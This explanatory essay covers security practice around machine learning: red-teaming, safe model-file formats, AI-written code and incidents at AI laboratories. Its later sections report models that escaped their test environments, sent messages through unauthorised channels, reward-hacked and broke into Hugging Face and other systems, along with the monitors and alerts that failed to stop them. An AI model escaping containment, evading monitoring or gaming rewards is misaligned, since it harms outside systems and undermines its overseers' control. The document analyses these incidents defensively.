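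The team starts with the harm a failure could cause and works back to ways of causing it. It tests whole systems, which matters because some of the weaknesses it found had little to do with the model. One was an ordinary software flaw in an AI product, which Microsoft then fixed. Someone who only typed questions into the model would probably have missed it. The team consults subject experts about harms that neither ML developers nor security specialists can judge. The product teams remain responsible for the repairs, and several rounds of attack and repair may follow.

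This is good evidence that a team with mixed skills can find both kinds of flaw. Microsoft didn't test whether such a team finds more than separate teams would, and the company is describing its own work.

A red team's list of findings can't show how many flaws the team missed. That number can be estimated by having two groups test the same system without talking to each other. Suppose one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's flaws, so its 10 may be about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 20. Together the groups found 16, leaving roughly four. If both groups tend to miss the same kinds of flaws, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Two groups of ML developers could therefore agree closely and wrongly conclude that few flaws remain.

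### Obstacles between testers and product teams

Even a skilled red team needs a company that wants to hear its findings. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with those who did. They recruited through social and professional networks and participants' referrals, then sorted the answers into themes. The participants included company staff, outside contractors and five university researchers. More than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience.

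Red-teaming often started only after developers had finished building the software, sometimes just before its release. By then a serious finding could delay the launch or force an expensive redesign, so some managers didn't want one. One tester said their boss "subtly hinted that we needed to let the blue team win", meaning the defenders.

Another tester's team got into a weather-prediction system and paused the sensors that supplied its data. The client's leaders had at first thought the team's fake disaster reports might be useful for promotion, but they later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The weakness was in the system's basic design, and the defenders had no way to fix it.

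Some companies aimed only to satisfy regulators. One participant tested only whether a model would produce any of 4,000 to 5,000 banned terms. An engineer at an online retailer said the company didn't want to be the least compliant in the industry but was content to be the second least. Red teams also tended to be small and junior. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

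Working closely with developers also had a drawback. One participant said that red teamers who knew how a model had been trained looked for flaws along the same lines as the developers and became less creative. A red team needs the developers' knowledge to understand the system, but it may do better to try some attacks before learning how the defences work.

Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development, when changes are cheaper and testers seem less disruptive. The design meeting in the insurance example serves a similar purpose. The recommendation is sensible, but the researchers didn't test whether it leads to more repairs. Seventeen interviews also can't show how common these obstacles are. Many of the participants looked for harmful content rather than security flaws, and conditions in China may differ from those elsewhere. Still, the pressure to avoid a late and expensive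 finding doesn't depend on the country or the kind of flaw. One remedy would be to have the red team report to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date.

### What should an AI red team test?

Some people in these interviews described red-teaming as imitating hackers, others as a form of content moderation. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) found the same confusion about what red-teaming is in industry and research, and warned that presenting it as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater".

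Both of them later contributed to *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, which argues that AI red-teaming is a specialised branch of ordinary cyber red-teaming. The best argument for this is that attackers take the easiest way in, whether through the model or the software around it, so a team that tests only one of them isn't imitating a real attacker. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 69 papers on cyber red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers described planning the exercise with the host organisation, scanning for weaknesses or exploiting ordinary software. The split is striking, although published papers are an imperfect guide to practice, as Microsoft's team shows.

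Security specialists also have decades of experience with tools, rules of engagement and the disclosure of flaws, which AI companies could use. For example, researchers once told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its model. OpenAI fixed the weakness, but Google later released models that had it too.

Critics of this view reply that AI is fundamentally different, and that borrowed procedures could impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. For example, many weaknesses in models have no patch. Sinha and colleagues answer that cybersecurity has dealt with such flaws before. Nobody can fully repair Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, so the industry blocks the known attacks and adds other layers of defence.

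Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to examine the organisation and society around a model as well as the model itself. Their best argument is that a system can do serious harm without an attacker, because of decisions made before anyone wrote any code. Suppose the CV scorer learned from past hiring decisions to mark down women. A team that imitated criminals would have no reason to look for this. They want a red team to question a project at seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement. At the start it would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. At the end it would check whether sensitive data remained in old backups. Policy experts, ethicists and people who know the field would work alongside the technical staff.

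The two sides are closer than their definitions of red-teaming suggest, and they disagree mainly about whether it needs an adversary. Majumdar and colleagues want AI red teams to learn from cybersecurity, though they aren't sure all its methods will apply to AI. Sinha and colleagues would consult psychologists or virologists if an exercise covered harms in those fields.

The narrower definition of red teaming seems more useful for finding vulnerabilities. Testers told to "get another customer's claim out of the company" know what to try and when they have succeeded, while "find out how this system could harm society" has no obvious end. A team with the broader goal might spend a two-week exercise without ever checking for an open database. But a purely technical team can stop too early. It could have found Microsoft's storage link that gave too much access without asking why the company's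 own scanner had marked it as a false alarm. A company could have the technical team work first and then give its findings to a broader group, which would look for the decisions and incentives that left each flaw in place.

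## Can safer tools replace security knowledge?

Training, security champions and joint reviews all depend on someone noticing a danger. The alternative is to build tools that make security mistakes impossible, or at least hard to make by accident. Wurster and van Oorschot argued for this in 2008, and Google has since tried it with thousands of developers.

### Google's argument for secure defaults

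In 2024, after about a decade of this work, Google's security engineers argued for it roughly as follows:

1. Good advice on avoiding common flaws has existed for decades, yet SQL injection and similar flaws still rank near the top of lists of dangerous weaknesses.
2. Developers can't follow the advice every time, even if they understand it. A large program has hundreds or thousands of places where a slip would create a vulnerability.
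3. Reviews, tests and scanners find only a fraction of the flaws afterwards.
4. The number of flaws therefore depends mostly on the languages, libraries and other tools that developers work with, and the people who design those tools should take responsibility for preventing them.

The second premise matters most. Whether a line of code is safe often depends on other code that its author has never read. For example, a developer may free memory that looks unused while a distant part of the program still needs it. Suppose a program has 1,000 risky places and developers get each one right 99.9% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that the program has no vulnerabilities is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Even an excellent course that halved the error rate would raise this only to about 61%, leaving a 39% chance of at least one vulnerability.

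One of Google's internal database libraries is designed to prevent SQL injection even if developers have never heard of it. The library accepts commands only as a special type of text, which developers can assemble from phrases written in the program but not from a user's input. A developer who tries to insert a surname typed by a user gets an error before the program runs.

Google used the same idea against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in another visitor's browser. Large applications such as Gmail each used to have tens of these flaws a year. By 2024, the yearly total across all applications built on the new frameworks was in the low single digits, and nobody had ever reported one in the web version of Google Photos. SQL injection had practically disappeared from Google's internal code. A small team of security engineers maintains these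 tools for many thousands of web developers.

These are Google's own figures, without a comparison group. But the drop is very large, and the same flaws stayed common elsewhere, so the tools probably caused most of it. No course discussed above has a comparable result. It is less clear whether an ML team could copy the method, because Google controls its own code and can make everyone use the same library. ML developers rely on public libraries and files from strangers, so someone outside their company usually has to change the default.

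### A model file that holds only numbers

A model file in the pickle format can call almost any function while it loads, so in 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, a format with no way to call one. A safetensors file has a short header that lists each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. For example, a header entry might describe a block with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns of two-byte numbers that fills the first 2,000,000 bytes after the header. The loader copies those bytes into memory, so the format gives an attacker nowhere to put a command.

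An attacker could still look for a bug in the loader, perhaps with a header that gives the wrong size. Hugging Face and two partners, including EleutherAI, therefore paid Trail of Bits, a security company, to examine the loader. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. They found missing checks that allowed one file to be valid in two formats at once, which the developers fixed.

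EleutherAI also said that pickle's danger was widely known among security specialists but not in the broader ML community. Safetensors protects developers who don't know about the danger. It also loaded files around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor, so even developers with no interest in security had a reason to switch. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), Safetensors was the default format for sharing models on Hugging Face by April 2026, and its developers were working with the PyTorch team to build it into PyTorch.

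Pickle is still in use, though. Qin and colleagues found it in 9.3% of popular recent repositories, which together contain 9,544 pickle-based model files. One of OpenAI's files gets 7.2 million downloads a month, and NVIDIA and IBM also publish pickle files. Older models add to the total. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found that repositories with only pickle models had more than 400 million downloads a month. Publishers who convert a model to safetensors often keep the pickle copy for older programs.

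### PyTorch's new default

Many developers will keep loading pickle files, so PyTorch tried to make loading them safer. Its loading function already had a restricted mode, which lets a pickle file call only a short approved list of functions, enough to rebuild blocks of weights. But developers had to switch the mode on, and the Bonn password experiment showed how little optional safeguards help people who aren't thinking about security. PyTorch made the restricted mode the default in version 2.6, released in early 2025. *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki's announcement of the change, cited the case of a ByteDance intern who had sabotaged large training runs, partly by planting malicious code in model files.

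The new default broke some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, and 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the restricted mode can't load. The maintainers of flair, a text-processing library, turned the restricted mode off so that their models would keep working. Anyone who loads a model through flair's usual function therefore loses that protection without choosing to.

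Developers can also switch off the restricted mode themselves, and the error message explains how. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the first option in the message is to load the file again without the restriction, which "will likely succeed", with a warning to do this only if the source is trusted. A developer with a deadline will probably decide that it is. The second option is to approve the function the file needs, which is safer but requires some idea of what the function does. A company can prevent individuals from making this decision with a setting that forces the restricted mode on for every PyTorch load on a machine, whatever the code specifies. The security team could apply this setting to all training machines, but would need the ML developers to report which models stop working.

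The restricted mode has had serious flaws of its own. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes one published that April, which let a malicious file run commands in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier despite the restriction. It affected careful developers who had switched the mode on by hand. Ji'an Zhou, who found the flaw, wrote in the report reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* that people chose the mode because PyTorch's documentation treated it as safe.

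Version 2.6 fixed that flaw, but Zhou found another. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) lists every version before 2.10.0 as affected, including those with the new default. The loader did not properly check some instructions or whether a file held as much data as it declared, so a crafted file could corrupt memory and possibly run code. PyTorch's developers had been fairly careful in their claims. Their *SECURITY.md* describes the restricted mode as secure "to our knowledge" and recommends safetensors for maximum safety.

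The default was still an improvement. An attacker used to need only one ordinary pickle instruction, and now needs an unpatched flaw or a user who turns the protection off. But people may trust the label too much. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports six previously unknown flaws in Keras and Skops, two other libraries with security features. Each flaw could let a file run code. Both libraries mainly save models in a data format instead of pickle, but loading a model still carries this risk because the loader rebuilds parts of a program from that data.

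The researchers also showed short loading scripts to 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models. Their average comfort rating was 4.5 out of 10 with Keras's "safe mode" off and 7.8 with it on. The number worried about malicious code fell from 44 to 8, and four of those eight were from cybersecurity. Some of the extra comfort was justified, because safe mode does block some attacks, but a developer who feels that safe may skip other precautions, such as opening the file on an isolated machine. Scanners can also mislead. When Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their two Skops attack files to Hugging Face, the site labelled both "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format.

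### What a default can't decide

Permissions are harder to secure by default than file formats. A cloud platform can start every new service with no permissions, but someone still has to decide which ones the CV scorer needs. A developer who grants them all to stop the error messages undoes the default. Google adds automatic checks and a second person's approval for changes to its live systems. An automatic check could have caught DeepSeek's open database if someone had first written a rule that databases must not be reachable from the internet.

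Safer tools also prevent only some poor designs. Google builds common decisions, such as how to encrypt traffic and check who is logging in, into the frameworks that its developers use. Its engineers accept that other threats are specific to one application. No library would have detected the insurance company's mistake of letting 2,000 employees use a model trained on letters that only 40 of them are allowed to read.

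A file format also can't make data trustworthy. A safetensors file stores a backdoored model's weights as accurately as a clean model's. It also leaves out the code that uses the weights, so the developer has to get that code elsewhere. Having every model on Hugging Face in safetensors would not have protected the people who ran the script in the fake OpenAI repository.

Someone also has to choose the defaults, and for ML tools this takes both professions, as PyTorch's list of approved functions shows. Some models in the popular YOLO image-recognition family need a Python function that fetches any part of an object by name. An ML developer knows that these models won't load without it, and a security specialist knows that an attacker could use it to reach functions that aren't on the list. The list has to be long enough that developers don't switch the protection off, but short enough to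 keep attackers out.

One compromise is a separate list for each library. PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, derives this list from the library's source code. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless ones. But Qin and colleagues point out that it failed on 36 of the 51 YOLO models. The lists also need maintenance, because libraries change and researchers find new ways around them.

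Safer tools therefore still require collaboration, but among fewer people. At Google, security engineers and framework developers solve a problem together once, and thousands of other developers benefit without having to work with the security team themselves. This is a far better use of four specialists than having them check 2,000 libraries and models a week. It also weakens the case for teaching every ML developer about every flaw.

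### How secure is code written by AI?

Many developers no longer choose the library or the function themselves. AI writes most of the new code at the leading laboratories. According to *VibeGuard* (2026), the head of Claude Code said in late 2025 that the tool had written all of his contributions to its code. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) estimates that AI writes about half of the code in organisations that have adopted AI coding tools.

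In the best-known early measurement, several generations of models ago, Pearce and colleagues found vulnerabilities in about 40% of GitHub Copilot's answers to security-sensitive tasks. Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, has since tested more than 100 models on 80 coding tasks. Its *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reported vulnerabilities in 45% of cases. In July 2026 the figure was 44%, although the models had become much better at writing code that works. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported that models built for coding were no more secure than general-purpose ones.

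The 44% is an average across models, and a company can choose a better one. Of the 11 new models that Veracode tested in 2026, GPT-5.5 did best, writing secure code in 68% of tasks, while six models scored between 50% and 53%. Laboratories have released stronger models since then. The tasks test known weaknesses, so the result doesn't mean that 44% of all AI-written code is vulnerable. It also doesn't show that people would do better. In the experiment by Jost and colleagues, an AI assistant made no significant difference to the security of freelancers' code.

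The models failed 85% of the time on cross-site scripting, the flaw that Google's frameworks nearly eliminated, according to Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026). A framework that adds the protection automatically works just as well for code written by a model, so AI-written code makes secure defaults more valuable. But a coding agent that runs into PyTorch's error message might still turn off the restriction by following the first suggestion. A company could check for this by searching the code its agents write for the setting that disables the restriction.

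AI agents seem to write insecure code partly because, like people, they overlook security risks that the task doesn't mention. *SecureVibe* (2026) found that agents were less than half as likely to have planned and tested effectively for such risks in their insecure solutions as in their secure ones. Training agents to plan and test for these risks raised the share of secure solutions by 6.9 percentage points on one benchmark and the share of working solutions by 13.6 points on another. The security gain is modest, but everyone who uses the model gets it at once, whereas a security course has to reach developers one by one.

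Most of these measurements cover flaws in a program's logic. *VibeGuard* describes a leak from Claude Code that happened because the developers packaged the application incorrectly for release, even though every line of its code was correct. A company that tested only the generated code would have missed this mistake.

### Who checks the AI reviewer?

AI can also look for security flaws. In August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described in *The Defender's Window* how the company was using its models for defence. According to Brockman, the models check code changes, help developers fix vulnerabilities before release, and make the first assessment of almost all security alerts. They also search OpenAI's systems for ways in, including accounts with excessive permissions, which no file format could have prevented. People still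 make the decisions with the greatest impact.

Brockman also had a model examine his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. Some involved settings he was only vaguely aware of and would not have known how to configure.

Finding flaws is only part of the work, as the unread report from the multinational team's penetration test showed. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* describes agents that also test whether a flaw is exploitable, merge duplicate reports, find the right owner and prepare a repair for a person to review. In one of its examples, Ramp, a financial technology company, fixed about 100 problems in six days this way. OpenAI sells the tools it recommends, and neither document reports how many flaws the models missed or how many false alarms they raised. The documents are good evidence that AI can do a lot of security work, but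 they do not show how much human checking is still needed.

If a model can find and repair a flaw that the developer has never heard of, the developer's knowledge matters less. Brockman's website supports this view, and so does the experience of Frederic Bull, security officer at the software company Gremlin. In Help Net Security's *The AI security question leaders should be asking instead*, Bull says his team handled about nine times as many vulnerabilities as the year before, with the same number of staff. AI also checks developers' plans against the company's security rules as they work, so developers can often propose a solution themselves and have a specialist review it.

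Bull nevertheless thinks experience has become more important. In his view, current AI matches many entry-level analysts and engineers, but someone has to recognise when it is confidently wrong. Experienced engineers also had to design the system that handled all those vulnerabilities.

Even a very accurate tool leaves some warnings for a person to judge. Suppose a company downloads 1,000 pickle models a year and one of them is malicious. In a test by Qin and colleagues, the scanner that Hugging Face uses wrongly flagged 25.1% of harmless models, which would give the company about 250 false alarms. Their own scanner, DITTO, wrongly flagged 0.7% and missed none of the 92 malicious models, so the company would get about seven false alarms and one correct warning. Eight files are easy to inspect, but someone who can't tell which one is malicious will either reject seven useful models or, after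 a few false alarms, approve the malicious one.

How much the person needs to know depends on the finding. If an agent demonstrates an attack on a copy of the system, almost anyone can see that the flaw is real, and repeating the attack shows whether the repair worked. A clean report is harder to judge, because the agent may have lacked the information it needed to find a flaw. The code alone doesn't show that the insurance company's shared drive contains letters from strangers, or that only 40 people should read the claims archive. Developers can probably leave most of the rules about passwords and file formats to their tools, but they still have to know what the system is for and who might want to abuse it.

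Bull worries that new security specialists will struggle to gain the experience they need to supervise AI, since AI now does much of the work that used to teach them. This is one manager's opinion, but if he is right, companies will have to train their future reviewers deliberately, perhaps by having them investigate some alerts before seeing the model's answer.

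## How have AI laboratories balanced research speed and security?

The leading AI laboratories can hire almost any security specialist they want, so they have less excuse for poor security than a small company with one data scientist. But they compete to release the most capable model, and their researchers expect to share ideas freely inside the company. OpenAI's record is the best documented, partly because current and former employees have talked to reporters. Most spoke anonymously, and people who complain to the press may not be typical of the staff.

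### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology. OpenAI told its staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, according to Fortune (2024), which summarised a July 2024 New York Times report. The hacker apparently had no connection with a foreign government.

After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo. He argued that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times report. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He said the company's stated reason was that he had leaked other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. According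 to The Daily Beast, an OpenAI spokesperson said the dismissal had nothing to do with the memo. Whoever is right, colleagues with similar concerns saw him lose his job after he raised them with the board.

OpenAI has since said that the hacker reached only channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service, that were open to the whole company. This may be true, but it isn't very reassuring, because anyone who gets hold of one employee's account can read those channels. The stolen material included details of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most important model, according to a Reuters report from November 2026 carried by NDTV.

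### Code that most researchers could read

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. This arrangement helps research because developers can see how another team solved a problem and quickly reuse the solution. Dividing the code by project would protect it better, but developers would have to ask for access and would sometimes duplicate each other's work.

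The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron used one of Anthropic's models to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems that included the repository.

OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains no model weights. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive research documents. These replies describe current practices, while some of the complaints date back to before ChatGPT's release in 2022, so both sides could be right.

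Three of the people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal research tools, such as the isolated environments in which researchers test models. Employees often changed these tools to suit their work, and nobody consistently checked the changes for security problems. A developer who loosens a setting to get an experiment running may weaken the isolation that security specialists rely on, without thinking of it as a security decision. OpenAI says it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

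### Warnings that managers set aside

DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a September 2026 New York Times article by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, reports another set of complaints. In the months before the summer's incidents, two employees emailed senior executives to say that nobody was properly monitoring OpenAI's newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees, who spoke anonymously, said the company added no new protections.

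This account rests partly on messages the reporters saw. The article discloses that the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them, but recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

Outsiders who reported flaws had similar trouble. When Hacktron told OpenAI about its break-in, Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Patrick Wardle of the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit security group, reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats on a compromised device. His report made no progress in the official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly. They responded well, and OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid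 $500. If reports move faster through personal contacts, a company will miss warnings from researchers who have none.

### Who knew what before the July incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face and elsewhere.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that an internal team noticed unpermitted internet access in late May and had also seen a model using an unauthorised way to exchange messages. On 5 July, the security team opened an incident after heavy activity by the models caused an outage. The people leading that response did not know about the messages or why they mattered. The team made repairs, and the tests resumed. OpenAI did not connect its models to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the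 attack.

Another chance to intervene came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to the models' messages, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop.

In late August OpenAI was still reviewing the practices behind these decisions, so it isn't clear why the May observation went no further. One plausible reason is that ML developers often see models take forbidden shortcuts to a good score, known as reward hacking, and usually just correct the task and carry on. A security specialist who heard that a program had reached the internet from a closed environment would be more likely to treat it as a break-in. A general security course might not have helped much, since the team could already see that the access was not allowed.

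A simple rule that any unpermitted internet access automatically counts as a security incident might have worked better, because the person who saw it wouldn't have had to judge how serious it was. The report would have gone into a record that security staff could search, so a responder who looked up the affected system on 5 July would have found the note from May.

A joint decision about whether to restart the tests would have provided another chance. Before the tests resumed, the head of the security response could have asked the research teams whether anyone had seen these models do something similar. The meeting might have taken half an hour. A security specialist might also have passed on the news of the access, but only if OpenAI had embedded one in the team that noticed it. Four people told Reuters that OpenAI often runs many tests at once, which makes it hard for staff to monitor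 everything, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*.

Passing information on is not enough if the recipients let the test continue, as the on-call staff did in June. Suppose that pausing a test costs $100,000 and that missing a real escape costs $20 million. Pausing is then cheaper on average if more than one alert in 200 is real. A run of 50 false alarms is very little evidence that the rate is lower than that, because such a run has a 78% chance of occurring if one alert in 200 is real, and a 36% chance even if one in 50 is. Stopping should therefore be the default, since staff who have just dealt with 50 false alarms will feel confident that the next one is false too.

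OpenAI has since adopted a similar approach. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also says it has clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a test or approve restarting it.

Jake Williams, a security practitioner on the faculty of the research firm IANS, would probably say that this overstates the importance of communication. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Williams argues that the security team already knew in July that the models were exploiting an internal system, and that it was negligent not to add monitoring then. This criticism is strong, because the leaders didn't need the news from May to decide to watch the rebuilt system closely. But that news would have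 made it much harder to treat the problem as an isolated outage.

### OpenAI's changes since July

Accounts of the most striking change differ. Reuters, citing one anonymous source, reported that OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security in August. India TV's *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws* calls them product engineers, and TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* reports that OpenAI asked a quarter of its developers to set aside some time for finding and fixing weaknesses. OpenAI speaks of security "sprints", which suggests a temporary effort. A sprint can clear a backlog of flaws without changing how a team works afterwards. The German software team described earlier cleared its backlog after its workshop and then went on building features as before.

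OpenAI has also brought in researchers from Cathedral Systems, a security start-up, who now work with OpenAI's own staff to attack its systems and check that repairs hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that the midpoints of OpenAI's bounty ranges for medium, high and critical flaws have more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product can now earn up to $30,000, or $100,000 in exceptional cases, before bonuses. These amounts far exceed the $500 for Wardle's team, but larger bounties alone won't prevent reports from getting stuck in a queue.

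OpenAI made a larger sacrifice when it slowed its research. It paused some training in August and moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and in late August its largest planned training run of one kind was still on hold. In September a new model got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. The New York Times reported that OpenAI then decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. According to the two employees, a release date had counted for more than a warning earlier in the year. Withholding Astra was only one decision, made while politicians and the press were watching, but it is the kind of evidence one would hope to see if the culture were improving.

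### Should one team own the biggest risks?

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks, including from cyberattacks and biological weapons, and designed ways to contain them. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded the team at the end of July, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI denies disbanding the team, but does not dispute that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate areas of risk. It says they all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

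There is a reasonable case for the change. Warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten, and its members may be far from the people who build the models. Someone in the cyber team will probably hear about an odd test result sooner than a central team would. OpenAI also slowed a model down over its hacking ability in August, after the reorganisation, so the process could evidently still stop something.

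The case against spreading safety staff across teams is that no single team sees everything. The people who have to object to a launch now work in teams that want to launch, and TNW points out that outsiders don't know who most of these people are. Jan Leike, who led an earlier safety team at OpenAI and left in 2024, told the Financial Times that the company was neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products".

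The summer's events make the second argument more persuasive. One team already had the information from May, but it did not reach another team, and placing experts in more teams creates more points where information may not be passed on. The incident also crossed the new boundaries, since it involved both hacking ability and models that ignored their instructions. Spreading the staff out could still work if Jain has a small group that compares reports from all the teams and can stop a test.

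### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic had a different kind of communication failure. In July 2026 it disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing. It said a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later search traced all four known cases to tests built by the same partner.

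The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but Anthropic began its review only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic found suspicious cases and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. If the timing is more than a coincidence, OpenAI's disclosure helped Anthropic find a problem it had missed for three months, which is a good reason for companies to share incidents.

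People on one OpenAI team had seen the problem, but nobody at Anthropic seems to have noticed it before the review, so a better way to pass on warnings would not have helped there. A joint check before each test, with one person from each company confirming that the environment was closed, would have been more useful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated check that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person.

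Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts of its recent internal tests of unreleased models. In the tests that used its own isolation tools, it found no model that had broken out to reach outside systems. Models had exploited various faulty settings, but this compromised no systems outside the test environment. In late October, Cathedral, the start-up that now tests OpenAI, said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has tried to keep a fairly open research culture, which helps intruders as much as it helps colleagues.

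Google has a much older security organisation and the secure frameworks described in the previous section, but Reuters reported that in January 2026 a jury convicted a former employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about its AI technology on behalf of China. Google's frameworks stop honest developers from making mistakes but do little against someone who already has permission to read the documents. The New York Times reported that Google and Meta have also disclosed that models escaped from tests and attacked other systems, so such incidents aren't limited to young companies.

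### Failed security or failed alignment?

Observers disagree about what kind of failure these incidents were. Many security practitioners, including Williams, believe the companies neglected basic precautions. Jessica Hebenstreit, also of IANS, thinks OpenAI's own report shows that the company lacked controls that could have prevented the incident. On this view, a company that runs a dangerous program should assume the program will misbehave, and should isolate and monitor it.

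Many people who work on AI safety see a failure of alignment, meaning the models did not pursue the goals their developers intended. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks OpenAI is relying more on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, and that this is producing more misaligned behaviour. If so, better isolation will only delay the problem, because each new model will be better at getting around it.

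OpenAI's findings partly support both sides. Its researchers saw cheating and unauthorised communication become more common during training that contributed to the model mainly responsible, and the training sometimes rewarded the cheating. That supports the alignment reading. But OpenAI also had tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning and had not used them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these tools would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI may be overestimating, because it improved the tools with the incident in mind. Even so, the estimate suggests that the two employees who complained about monitoring were right about what was missing.

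An essay in AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter whose writers expect AI to change society gradually, takes a position between the two. It treats the incidents mainly as a security problem and argues that known methods would have prevented the one at Hugging Face. But it argues that 30-year-old security practices are not enough. It describes controlling a capable agent from the outside as an unsolved research problem, and recommends spending extra money on that rather than on alignment. It also calls for standards for how laboratories are run, so that they use the methods they have. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads a research non-profit, told the New York Times that OpenAI had very bad security and sloppy training practices.

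The middle position seems right for 2026. Perfect alignment would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not have kept Hacktron out of OpenAI's repository or stopped the hacker in 2023. Good isolation would have protected Hugging Face even from a misaligned model. Anthropic's cases also fit the security explanation better, because the company had told the models they were in a simulation. The OpenAI incident is harder to blame on a faulty setup alone, because the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet.

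The disagreement creates a practical problem for ML developers and security specialists. Developers who regard a model's strange behaviour as an alignment question will report it to alignment researchers, while specialists who regard it as an intrusion will look for a stolen password. The observation from May needed to reach both alignment researchers and security specialists.

### Is competition the cause?

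Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so intense. Reuters reported that some employees who raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders got the same impression. An essay in the newsletter Interconnects likewise blames frenetic competition and San Francisco's culture for laboratories' failure to watch their models closely enough. If these accounts are right, the laboratories knew what to do but chose speed, and more security training would change little.

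The executives' reply to the two employees is the best evidence for this view. They had received a specific warning and gave the release schedule as their reason. They may also have thought the danger was small. The headline of TNW's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* suggests this, since people who underestimate a model will see less reason to delay a test.

Competition is a poor explanation for what happened on 5 July. The leaders of the security response hadn't received the news from May, so they couldn't have weighed it against a deadline. People also often neglect security when they aren't competing. The Bonn students who stored passwords in plain text had no competitors, and Microsoft's researchers published their storage link two years before ChatGPT came out.

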